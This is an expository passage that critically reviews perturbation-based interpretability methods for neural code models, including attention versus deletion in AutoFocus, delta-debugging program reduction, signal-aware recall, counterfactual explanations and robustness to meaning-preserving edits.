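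Deleting statements can produce off-distribution inputs, as grey squares can in images. It can also change the correct label. A bubble sort without its comparison is no longer a bubble sort, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when its face is covered. If a network becomes less confident in the label "bubble sort" after the comparison is deleted, it may be classifying the altered program correctly. The drop still shows that the network's output depends on the comparison, but not that the network would need the comparison to tell bubble sort from the other algorithms it was trained to recognize.

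### How AutoFocus works

In *AutoFocus*, Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019) applied deletion to networks that classify programs by the algorithm they implement. They cite Zeiler and Fergus's projection and Fong and Vedaldi's perturbation as earlier ways of interpreting networks, but use only perturbation. They wanted to know whether attention scores, which a network produces in a single run, could replace measurements of the effect of deleting each statement. For a program of 100 statements, those measurements take 101 runs, one for the full program and one for each deletion.

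The networks take a program as a syntax tree or as a graph with additional edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers called its state. The tree network updates a node's state from its children, while the graph network uses the node's own state, its neighbours' states and the type of edge between them. After several rounds, a node's state also contains information about the surrounding code.

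The network must then combine all the states into one vector for the whole program. An earlier tree network did this with max pooling, which Bui and colleagues replaced because it doesn't show which node contributed most. (Switches would show which node supplied each number in the vector, but they don't give each node a single score.) Their replacement is an attention layer, which learns a vector a and gives node i, with state hᵢ, the weight

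αᵢ = exp(hᵢ · a) / [exp(h₁ · a) + … + exp(hₙ · a)]

This is the softmax function again, applied to nodes instead of classes. The program's vector is the weighted sum y = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ.

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network with its attention layer.
2. Run it on a test program. Record its confidence in the correct class, and add up the attention weights within each statement.
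3. Delete a statement from the tree or graph, with its edges and everything nested in it, and run the network again. Do this for each statement.
4. Record the change in confidence for each deletion.
5. Compute the correlation between the attention scores and these changes across the program's statements.
6. Colour the program text so that statements with more attention appear darker.

The network never compiles the program, so it can still process a tree in which `n` has no declaration. In a graph with data-flow edges, deleting statement 1 would also remove the edges from that declaration to the uses of `n` in the two loops, which could change the states of the remaining nodes.

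Bui and colleagues describe step 3 in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They list deleting only one statement at a time among their limitations, but they also describe a "greedy" order, in which the procedure deletes nested statements before the statement that contains them and goes back one statement if the classification becomes wrong. Going back makes sense only if earlier deletions stay in place. In the bubble sort, the procedure might then have deleted the body of statement 4 before deleting statement 4 itself, in which case statement 4's score would reflect only the comparison.

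### The sign of the change

Bui and colleagues define the change for statement s as

δ(s) = c(program without s) − c(program)

where c is the confidence in the correct class. They add that a higher δ may indicate a more important statement. But if deleting a statement lowers the confidence, δ is negative, while a statement with no effect has the higher value of 0.

Suppose the original confidence is 0.6. The table gives the change under the printed definition and two alternatives:

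| Confidence after deletion | New minus old | Old minus new | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the printed definition, a positive correlation would mean that attention tends to be highest on statements whose deletion lowers confidence least or even raises it. This would contradict the paper's conclusion. If the change was instead calculated as old confidence minus new, attention tends to be highest on statements that support the correct class. If the absolute change was used, statements with high attention would tend to have a large effect, but it could either help or hurt.

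A mistake in the formula is the most likely explanation, because Bui and colleagues describe the result throughout as a match between attention and importance. It is unclear from the paper which of the two alternatives they used.

### What the correlation shows

The dataset contained 1,023 Java programs from GitHub that implement ten sorting algorithms. About 70% were used for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The evaluation used only the graph network, which classified 85% of about 200 test programs correctly. The Pearson correlation between attention and the change in confidence within each program averaged 0.65 across programs, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

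Pearson's correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a linear function of the other explains. That share is 42% at the mean correlation of 0.65 but only 15% at 0.39, one standard deviation lower, so attention predicts the effect of deletion much better for some programs than for others. The mean is unlikely to be due to chance, because if there were no relationship, positive and negative correlations would roughly cancel out over 200 programs.

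Some of the agreement follows from how the attention layer works. Suppose a statement has a total attention of α and its nodes have the weighted average state h. If deleting it leaves the other nodes' states unchanged, the program's vector changes from y to y′, where

y′ − y = [α / (1 − α)] · (y − h)

The factor in front is about 0.01 for a statement with 1% of the attention and 1 for a statement with 50%. Deleting a statement with little attention therefore can't change the vector much unless it also changes the states of other nodes. In a graph network, a deletion can change those states, which is one reason the correlation may be below 1.

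Nesting may also inflate the correlation. An outer loop contains more nodes than a single assignment, so it can collect more attention, and deleting it removes more code. In the bubble sort, suppose that the attention is spread evenly over the seven statements and that the network relies only on the comparison in statement 4. Let a statement's attention include everything nested in it, and let each deletion start from the full program:

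| Deleted statement | Total attention | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 0 |
| 2 (contains 3–7) | 6/7 | 0.5 |
| 3 (contains 4–7) | 5/7 | 0.5 |
| 4 (contains 5–7) | 4/7 | 0.5 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 1/7 each | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97, even though the attention gives no special weight to the comparison. Whether this happened in the experiment depends on how Bui and colleagues added up the attention. They say they summed it over "all children" of a statement, which could mean its direct children or everything below it. Correlating the drops with the number of nodes in each statement would have shown how much of the 0.65 comes from size alone, but they don't report that correlation.

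Bui and colleagues always use the confidence in the correct class, even for the 15% of programs that the network misclassified. If the network labels a merge sort "quicksort", the scores show which statements affect the confidence in "merge sort" but don't directly explain the label "quicksort".

The study also checks attention against deletion but checks neither against an independent standard. Deletion measures what happens when a statement is missing, so the correlation is evidence about the network. But deleting an important statement can have no effect if another statement provides the same clue. A better test would plant a known clue, such as an otherwise irrelevant statement that appears only in the training programs for bubble sort, and check whether both measures identify it.

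Bui and colleagues also hope that the coloured text will help programmers understand code faster by highlighting the statements that matter. They acknowledge that they have not tested this with programmers, and they call their evaluation preliminary.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) had already made a similar comparison on text in *Attention is not Explanation* and reached the opposite conclusion. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, so the state at each word also reflects the words around it. They removed one word at a time and compared the size of the change in output with the word's attention weight. Because they ignored the direction of the change, their measure doesn't have the sign problem.

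They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ ranged from −0.01 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Jain and Wallace called the relationship weak, while Bui and colleagues called theirs strong.

The results may be closer than those descriptions suggest, because τ is usually lower than Pearson's correlation. For two normally distributed measures with a Pearson correlation r, τ is (2/π) · arcsin(r), so a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a τ of about 0.45. This conversion is only rough because attention scores aren't normally distributed, but it puts AutoFocus near the top of Jain and Wallace's range rather than far above it.

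Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network in which each word's state depends on that word alone. Its τ was about 0.375 higher on average. This fits the formula for y′ − y, which is exact when deleting one part leaves the other states unchanged. Like the BiLSTM's states, the nodes of the graph network in AutoFocus exchange information before the attention layer combines them. A high weight on the `if` node may therefore reflect information from the assignments inside it.

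In their more controversial experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but not the text. For a negative film review, the original attention was highest on "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output. Shuffling the weights at random also often had little effect. They concluded that one can't attribute a prediction to the words with the highest attention if very different weights would have produced the same prediction.

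Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one trained network would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if it is not the only one.

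They therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. This was possible, but the attention couldn't differ as much as when Jain and Wallace chose the weights freely. To test whether the weights were useful outside the original network, they gave them to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, on two tasks:

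| Source of the weights | Diabetes in hospital notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model most, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. But on a third task, telling acute from chronic anaemia, the altered weights helped just as much. The experiment is also weaker evidence about how the original network reached its predictions, because a word can be useful for a task even if that network didn't rely on it.

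This dispute affects AutoFocus less than the titles of the two papers suggest. AutoFocus relies on a correlation between attention and deletion, the kind of evidence both sides accept, and doesn't assume that only one set of weights is possible. But the altered weights are still a reason to read the coloured program cautiously. If another network could classify the bubble sort equally well while giving most of its attention to a different statement, the darkest statement may not be the only one that could have led to the label.

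Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggest a simple check that would suit AutoFocus. They retrained the network with equal attention weights. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Bui and colleagues report no result for equal weights, so it is unclear whether their graph network needs its attention layer to recognise sorting algorithms.

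Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones. AutoFocus is meant both to help programmers read code and to interpret the network, so both properties matter. Its deletion experiment concerns only faithfulness. Testing whether the highlighted statements are plausible or useful would require a study with programmers.

Later researchers also tested attention by deletion. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and measured how soon the prediction changed. Combining each attention weight with its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still treats whether attention explains predictions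 as an open question, and checks its own attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences from descriptions of legal cases.

*Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more basic objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers need attention to be faithful when other methods already measure importance. For AutoFocus, one possible reason is that using attention takes less computation than deleting every statement, but using a gradient does too. Bui and colleagues mention gradients and LIME as possible additions, but they didn't test whether either predicts the effects of deletion better than attention does.

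## Shrinking and editing a program while watching the prediction

Deleting one statement at a time, as AutoFocus does, can miss redundant code. Program reduction instead leaves the deleted code out and keeps deleting as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The result is a short program that is enough for the model to make the same prediction, like the part of a photograph that the preservation game keeps.

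### Delta debugging on eight tokens

Researchers usually reduce programs with delta debugging, a technique from software testing. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) credits Zeller and Hildebrandt with its first version, ddmin. Developers first used it to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, according to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) by Suneja, Zheng and colleagues. Given a long web page that crashes the browser, ddmin looks for a small part of the page that still crashes it. Given a program and a code model, it looks for a small part of the program for which the model still makes the same prediction.

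1. Split the tokens into n chunks, starting with n = 2.
2. Run the model on each chunk alone. If one chunk gives the original prediction, keep only that chunk and start again with n = 2.
3. Otherwise, leave out each chunk in turn. If the prediction survives, drop that chunk, lower n by 1 (but not below 2) and go back to step 1.
4. If nothing in steps 2 and 3 works, double n and try again. Stop when the chunks are already single tokens.

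Suppose a program has eight tokens and the model needs tokens 2 and 7 for its prediction:

| Tokens left | Chunks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1234, 5678 | neither half is enough |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 12, 34, 56, 78 | dropping 12 fails, dropping 34 works |
| 1 2 5 6 7 8 | 12, 56, 78 | dropping 12 fails, dropping 56 works |
| 1 2 7 8 | 12, 78 | neither half is enough |
| 1 2 7 8 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | dropping 1 works |
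| 2 7 8 | 2, 7, 8 | dropping 2 or 7 fails, dropping 8 works |
| 2 7 | 2, 7 | neither token is enough, so the search stops |

If the search stores its results, it runs the model on only 16 of the 255 possible shorter versions. In the worst case, the number of runs grows with the square of the program's length.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining token would change the prediction, but a smaller result may exist. Suppose the model would also make its prediction from tokens 3, 4 and 8. In the second row, dropping 12 now works, and the search ends with 3 4 8. If the search tried the chunks from right to left, it would end with 2 7. Both results are 1-minimal, but they explain the same prediction with entirely different tokens.

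Removing two tokens together may also work where removing either one fails. For example, removing only one bracket of a pair makes a program invalid, so a search that accepts only valid programs can leave in brackets that the prediction doesn't depend on.

### What four code models needed

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied ddmin to four networks. Two of them, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, predict the name of a Java method from its body, using paths through the syntax tree. The other two, a recurrent network (RNN) and a transformer, look for places in Python functions where a programmer used the wrong variable, and point to the right one. All the predictions in this table were correct:

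| Model | Average tokens before | Removable tokens removed | Programs tried | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 76 | 62.4% | 351 | 106 |
| Code2Seq | 76 | 61.2% | 355 | 59 |
| RNN | 82 | 93.6% | 237 | 3.7 |
| Transformer | 82 | 89.4% | 241 | 3.0 |

The percentages for the last two models exclude variable names, which the search had to keep because every occurrence was a possible answer. Rabin and colleagues write that one can remove as much as 90% of the tokens, but their plots of all tokens show programs shrinking to between a half and a fifth of their original length. Their narrower finding, that the two misuse detectors need hardly anything besides the variable names, is still striking.

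In one example, Code2Vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. The method's body called the parent class's `onCreate` and then set up a screen layout. Reducing the method character by character left `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, in which the only clue in the body is the call to a method of the same name. During the reduction, the model's probability for `onCreate` fell to 0.46, rose to 0.86 after further deletions, and ended at 0.79. On code this badly damaged, the model's confidence evidently depends on more than the amount of useful evidence left.

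Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models take shortcuts and pay little attention to a function as a whole. The claim about shortcuts is well supported, though the shortcut in the example is sensible, since a method that overrides another often calls it. Reduction can't establish the claim about attention, because even when one call is enough to produce the prediction, other parts of the full function may also have affected it.

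The amount of code a model needs for a prediction does not indicate whether the prediction is right. Averaged over all models, the search removed 62.9% of the tokens for correct predictions and 64.8% for wrong ones.

Reducing a program can also leave different evidence for different models, even when they give the same answer. In one Python function, a call contained `mtime` in place of the programmer's `name`. The RNN's reduced program mainly kept the faulty call, while the transformer's kept a later assignment to `mtime`, which is odd if the variable was already in use. Either clue would help a programmer find the mistake.

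Rabin and colleagues also compared the reduced programs with the tokens that received the most attention. On average, the two sets shared 64% of their tokens for Code2Vec and 73% for Code2Seq. They consider this a large overlap but don't report how much to expect by chance. If about 38% of a program's tokens remain after reduction, a random selection of the same size would share about 38% of its tokens with the reduced program, so the measured overlaps are about 26 and 35 percentage points above chance.

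Reduction works best when the prediction depends on a few separate tokens. If a model relied on the number of lines in a program, for example, the search would stop early, and a reader couldn't tell why from the remaining code.

### Keeping every reduced program grammatical

Code2Vec and Code2Seq accept only programs that parse, and only about a tenth of ddmin's candidates parsed. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) therefore replaced ddmin with Perses, a reducer that uses the language's grammar. Perses parses the program into a tree and deletes a branch only if the rest is still grammatical and the model still makes the same prediction. It can delete a pair of brackets and everything between them in one step. One deletion can make another possible, so Perses goes over the tree repeatedly until it can't delete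 any more branches.

On 350 Java methods, Perses removed 20% more tokens than ddmin on average, in 70% fewer steps and about half the time. For methods of around 100 lines, the time fell from 17 minutes with ddmin to 8 with Perses. These times exclude loading the model, which Perses had to repeat at every step, so the practical gain was smaller.

The two reducers don't always keep the same code. For one method that Code2Seq correctly named `main`, reduction by characters kept the identifier `Main` in the body, reduction by tokens kept the argument `args`, and Perses kept the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues welcome these as multiple explanations of one prediction. But the choice of reducer partly determines what remains, so it would be misleading to present any single reduced program as *the* reason for the prediction.

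According to *AutoDiDact* (2026), some of the many available reducers change the order in which ddmin restarts, others choose deletions with a probabilistic model, and one alternates ordinary reduction with changes proposed by a large language model. Most of this work aims to make bug reports smaller, so any short input that still triggers the bug is enough, but an explanation has to meet a higher standard.

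To find tokens that recur across programs, Rabin and colleagues called a token "key" if it appeared in at least half of the reduced programs for one method name. For Code2Seq, the key tokens for `main` were `void`, `String` and `args`. The only key token for `init` was `void`, which hardly distinguishes it from other methods, and `get` had none.

They then tested the key tokens by renaming variables to `var` and counting how often the prediction changed. With the key tokens found by Perses, the results were:

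| Renamed variables | Code2Vec | Code2Seq |
|---|---|---|
| Any variable in the full program | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| Key variables in the full program | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| Variables in the reduced program | 46.6% | 65.0% |

The second row is the best evidence that reduction finds tokens that matter in the original program, because the test uses a different change from the one that selected the tokens. The last row is less informative because Perses stops when it can't remove any more code without changing the prediction, so replacing part of what remains is bound to change the prediction often.

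### Does the reduced program still contain the bug?

Deleting code can change a program's correct label, which makes a drop in confidence hard to interpret. Suneja and colleagues turned this problem into a test for networks that detect security flaws. If a network flags a function because of a bug, it should stop flagging the function once the bug is gone. The test works as follows:

1. Take a function with a known bug that the network correctly flags.
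2. Reduce it with ddmin. Accept a shorter version only if it compiles, the network still flags it, and it contains either the original bug or no bug at all.
3. Check whether the final version still contains the bug. For this, Suneja and colleagues mostly used Infer, a program that finds bugs by analysing code without running it.

Ordinary recall is the share of buggy functions that the network flags. Signal-aware recall counts a flagged function only if its reduced version still contains the bug:

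signal-aware recall = (flagged functions that keep their bug) / (all buggy functions)

They tested a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (RNN) and a graph network (GNN) on three datasets. The CNN uses the same number and size of filters as Russell and colleagues' detector. Two of the datasets, s-bAbI and Juliet, contain artificial programs, and the third contains code from GitHub projects such as OpenSSL.

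| Dataset | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | CNN | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| s-bAbI | RNN | 95.9% | 59.6% |
| s-bAbI | GNN | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet | CNN | 99.9% | 77.0% |
| Juliet | RNN | 98.6% | 76.0% |
| Juliet | GNN | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| GitHub | CNN | 54.9% | 46.2% |
| GitHub | RNN | 61.8% | 52.4% |
| GitHub | GNN | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The drop is about 37 percentage points on s-bAbI but only about 9 on GitHub. The smaller drop doesn't make the GitHub detectors trustworthy, since their accuracy was only 57–60%. The difference suggests that near-perfect results on artificial programs depend a good deal on quirks of those programs.

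In one of the Juliet functions, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The reduced version no longer copies anything, but the convolutional network still flags it. The remaining code includes an empty loop that never ends, which may be a flaw but is not a buffer overflow.

Suneja and colleagues regard signal-aware recall as an upper bound, because ddmin may stop at a 1-minimal program that contains the bug and miss a smaller one that doesn't. ddmin also couldn't reduce some functions at all, mostly because shorter versions didn't compile, so they kept their bugs.

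However, the search can also favor the network's mistakes, because it tries many shortened programs and keeps any that the network flags. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of short, bug-free programs, and the search tries 40 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The search then continues from that program, and the bug is unlikely to come back. A low score may therefore partly measure how often the network errs on unfamiliar fragments, rather than what it relied on in the full function. Running the detectors on bug-free functions shortened at random would help separate the two.

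On both artificial datasets, the functions on which the three networks passed the test overlapped by more than 90%. Suneja and colleagues infer that all three learned the same quirks. This is plausible, but the networks were also tested with the same reducer, compiler and bug checker, any of which could make the test easier to pass on certain functions.

### Small edits that change the prediction

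Reduction finds code that is enough to keep a prediction. A counterfactual explanation is meant to show what change to the code would make a warning go away, which is usually what a programmer wants to know. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) develops such explanations for three Facebook models that review code changes. One predicts whether a change will slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether it might spread untrusted data.

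They define a counterfactual explanation as an edit that meets three conditions:

- The model's prediction changes.
- The correct answer changes too.
- The edited program looks natural, like those the model was trained on.

The second condition separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example, which changes the prediction even though the correct answer stays the same. The third is meant to exclude off-distribution inputs, like the image of a cup with swirls along its rim that Fong and Vedaldi's mask search produced.

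The search for an edit goes as follows:

1. Hide one token of the program.
2. Ask a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden tokens from the code on both sides, for likely replacements.
3. Run the code-review model on each edited program. If the prediction changes, record the edit.
4. If no replacement works, keep the token as a candidate. Extend the most promising candidate by one more token and repeat.

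When the search replaces an identifier, it replaces every occurrence in the change. This rule came from interviews with three engineers, who found it useless to rename a class in one line but not in the next. Edits that were far apart also confused them, so the method favors edits that are close together.

In one example, a programmer had replaced a call to `genStoreHandle` with a call to `genHandle`, and the model predicted a slowdown. The search found that the prediction would change if the new call were `genSimple` instead. The programmer can therefore start by checking that call before looking at the rest of the change.

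The search can't check the second condition because it has no access to the correct answers. Cito and colleagues argue that if a model is accurate on natural programs, a change in its prediction usually means that the correct answer has changed too. In one of their own examples, though, the model for untrusted data stopped giving a warning when the search renamed the variable `$content` to `$count`. The code still stores the same data in the same place, so by their definition this is closer to an adversarial example than to a counterfactual explanation. It still shows that the warning depended on a name.

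Three engineers and researchers at Facebook judged explanations for 30 predictions of the first two models. They found 25 explanations useful, nine of them very useful, and in 26 cases they correctly judged whether the prediction was right. Their strongest reason to distrust a prediction was often that its explanation made no sense. Some complaints were about replacements that called a method the class didn't have, so code to which a language model assigns high probability isn't always valid.

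The study doesn't compare the participants' judgments with and without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. One participant also warned of confirmation bias, since it is easy to accept an explanation that fits what one already suspects.

For the third model, Cito and colleagues compared the explanations with reasons that experts had written. They sampled 30 changes but could use only 11, because they found no edit of five tokens or fewer for the others. In 10 of the 11, at least one of the top five explanations overlapped with the expert's reason by half or more. They also ran an older method that deletes tokens until the prediction changes. Counting ties, replacing tokens did best in 10 cases and deleting them did best in two.

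This supports replacing tokens over deleting them, but less strongly than the score suggests, because the study included only changes that had an edit of at most five tokens. Replacement found such an edit in all 11 cases, while deletion found none in four of them. For the other 19 of the 30 changes, a programmer using the tool would have received no short explanation.

### Edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

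Renaming `$content` is a meaning-preserving transformation, an edit that changes how a program is written but not what it does. If such an edit changes the prediction, the model relies on how the program is written. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Variable names are reasonable evidence for what a method should be called, and a programmer would also find it harder to name a method whose variables had meaningless names. But variable names are irrelevant if the task is to predict what a program outputs.

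Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019), in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, tried such edits on Code2Vec. The model correctly predicted the name `isPrime` for a method that used a `for` loop. When the same calculation used a `while` loop, it predicted `skip`, and `isPrime` wasn't among its top five predictions. They tried five kinds of edit on a small set of examples and called the results preliminary.

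*CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) automated the search for harmful edits. It used ten kinds of edit, including renaming a variable, adding an unused one, and inserting a branch that can never run. At each step, the tool tried all ten and kept the version that activated the largest number of previously inactive units. It stopped after three edits, because after ten the inserted code would have made up about 60% of the program.

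The edited programs lowered performance by 22.1% for Code2Seq, 27.6% for Code2Vec and 84.8% for NeuralCodeSum, a transformer that describes code in English. Training on edited programs then improved all three. The edits were deliberately unhelpful, with random strings as names for the unused variables, so these figures reflect how much edits can lower performance more than how the models perform on ordinary code.

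Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, chose more natural edits. They started with 164 short Java programs, each containing a bug, and asked five models to repair them. A bug counted as fixed if at least one of ten attempts passed all the tests. New names came from language models trained on code, and each program had only one identifier renamed. The table gives the relative change in the share of bugs fixed, from the worst-affected model to the least affected:

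| Edit | Change in bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | −57% to −51% |
| Rename the method | −8% to −3% |
| Rename a parameter | −6% to +5% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | −17% to −5% |
| Swap the two sides of `==` or `!=` | −14% to −7% |
| Add a log statement | −10% to +2% |
| Add a `try`–`catch` block | −43% to −10% |

Rabbi and Yang attribute the result in the first row to the models' reliance on familiar names. But this doesn't explain why renaming a parameter, which uses the same procedure, does almost no harm. The result in the last row is also doubtful, because a `try`–`catch` block can change what a program does. In the paper's illustration, the declaration of `r` moves inside the block, so any line after the block that uses `r` would no longer compile.

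The five models are versions of PLBART and CodeT5, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Rabbi and Yang chose them because they were the only publicly available models trained for this repair task and evaluated on these programs. They warn that the results may not apply to newer kinds of models.

The evidence on other models is mixed. According to *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), one study found that models write worse code after changes to names, syntax or formatting, and another found unstable predictions of program output. A third found that models trained to fill in hidden code still predicted well after renaming and reordering, which suggests they had learned something about what code does.

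In the most recent study, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave 14 language models short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark, and asked for the output on a given input. The task suits this kind of test because renaming a variable can't change the correct answer. In one version they replaced every identifier with a common but irrelevant name from popular Python projects, and in another they applied four kinds of syntax edit, such as exchanging loops and adding code with no effect. In a separate test, they changed the input values and left the code alone.

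| Version | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2% | 99.2% | 67.8% |
| Syntax edits | about 76% | 95.8% | 61.7% |
| New names | about 76% | 98.4% | 61.3% |
| New input values | 79.6% | 99.4% | 62.9% |

The last row covers only 684 of the programs, on which the original accuracies were 99.1%, 99.1% and 64.9%.

Gemini 3 Pro's predictions hardly depend on names and only slightly on syntax, whereas a `while` loop confused Code2Vec. GPT-5.2 loses about 23 points when either one changes, but it also loses about 20 when the code stays the same and only the input changes. Reliance on the form of the code can't explain that 20-point loss. The model may have seen the benchmark's answers during training, which would make it do well on the original questions and worse on any variation. Spiess and colleagues also used each model's default settings, which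 may allow different amounts of reasoning before an answer. Testing the models on newly written functions, with and without the edits, would remove the uncertainty about training data, and fixing the amount of reasoning would reduce the uncertainty about settings.

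## Perturbation applied to large code models, and comparison with programmers

AutoFocus and program reduction explain models that return a label or a name, so the change in one probability shows how much an edit matters. A model that writes code returns hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. Anyone perturbing its prompt has to choose which probabilities to track, and whether to keep the code the model first wrote or let it write new code for every altered prompt.

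### Scoring a program instead of a label

A language model writes a program y one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt x and the tokens already written. The log-probability of the whole program is the sum

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) applies occlusion by deleting each word of a building regulation in turn and measuring how much the log-probability of a target Python script changes. Other methods measure the effect on a single token. ReAgent, described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), replaces each context token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in, for example, the next token's log-probability.

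The same word can get very different scores depending on what one tracks. Suppose a prompt asks for the largest value in a list "using NumPy", and the model writes `import numpy as np` and then `return np.max(xs)`. With invented probabilities, deleting "NumPy" from the prompt might have this effect on the code already written:

| Token | Full prompt | Without "NumPy" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
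| `numpy` in the first line | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| `np` in the last line | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| `max` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The word has a score of about 2.2 for the program as a whole, but nearly zero for the `np` in the last line, because the import line already makes `np` likely. Without the word, however, the model would probably have written neither the import line nor the `np` in the last line. This is the redundancy problem again, except that here the model's own output duplicates part of the prompt.

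*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measures how scoring generated tokens along with the prompt affects attributions when models answer general questions. Using gradients along a path from a baseline, it attributed 29% to the tokens the model had already generated and 25% to the question. Holding the generated tokens fixed and scoring only the prompt changed about half of the top five prompt tokens. Code may behave differently, but a program's later lines also depend heavily on its earlier ones.

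One can test that dependence by editing the output instead of the prompt. *TokenScope* (2026) presents a tool that lets a user replace any token in generated code and have the model continue from there. In its example, a user changes `return` to `print` in a sorting function and compares the two continuations.

Having the model write new code for each altered prompt avoids keeping the earlier lines fixed, but it requires a way to compare two programs. A common measure, BLEU, counts the short runs of tokens they share. Harmlessly renaming variables lowers the score, but changing `>` to `<` barely affects it, even when the change makes a sorting function return its numbers in the wrong order. Running both programs on the same tests would come closer to measuring what a programmer cares about.

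Generating new code after each perturbation also takes more computation than scoring a fixed program. A model can score a 200-token program in a single pass, but writing a new one takes a step for each token. Deleting each word of a 30-word prompt in turn therefore takes 30 passes if the program is fixed, or about 6,000 steps if the model writes a new one each time. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attributions for models that read images and text, keeps the generated text fixed and reduces the number of passes by perturbing tokens in at most 20 groups.

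### Estimating an average effect

Perturbing one prompt explains one output, whereas *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) examines how a property of code, such as the presence of a bug, affects a model's predictions in general. The paper treats this as a problem of causal inference, with the property as the treatment and the quality of the model's predictions as the outcome. A confounder is a third factor that influences both, such as the length of a method. Longer methods may contain more bugs and also be harder to predict, so bugs would seem to worsen predictions even if they had no effect.

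An invented example shows the correction. Let the outcome be an error score that depends only on length:

| Code | Share of long methods | Error on long methods | Error on short methods | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 75% | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Fixed | 25% | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

The raw averages differ by 1. If both groups had the same mixture, half long and half short, both averages would be 3 and the difference would disappear. In general, for treatment t and confounder z, the observed and adjusted distributions of the outcome Y are

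p(Y | t) = Σ p(Y | t, z) · p(z | t)

p(Y | do(t)) = Σ p(Y | t, z) · p(z)

Both sums run over the values of z. The notation do(t) means setting the treatment instead of observing it. The average treatment effect is the difference between the expected outcomes under the two treatments.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a graph of what influences what, including the suspected confounders.
2. Use the graph to work out which variables to adjust for.
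3. Estimate the average effect. For a treatment with two values, such as buggy and fixed, Palacio and colleagues match programs with similar estimated chances of being in either group.
4. Try to refute the estimate, for instance by replacing the treatment with random values, which should bring the effect to zero.

They applied it to a dataset of 64,722 Java methods, containing buggy code and its corrected version. The outcome was cross-entropy, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the actual tokens. For the raw association they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The GRU in the table is a type of recurrent network.

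| Model | Distance between buggy and fixed | Adjusted average effect |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.73 | −0.0003 |
| GRU | 0.23 | −0.00002 |
| GPT-2 with 6 layers | 0.67 | −0.0002 |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that bugs don't causally influence these models' predictions and that confounding produced the strong association. The first conclusion fits the near-zero effects, but the second is doubtful. The confounder they mainly suspect is the number of tokens, which has a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-2's cross-entropy. The number of tokens can confound the comparison only if it also differs between buggy and fixed code, and they found that it hardly differs (a distance of only 0.06).

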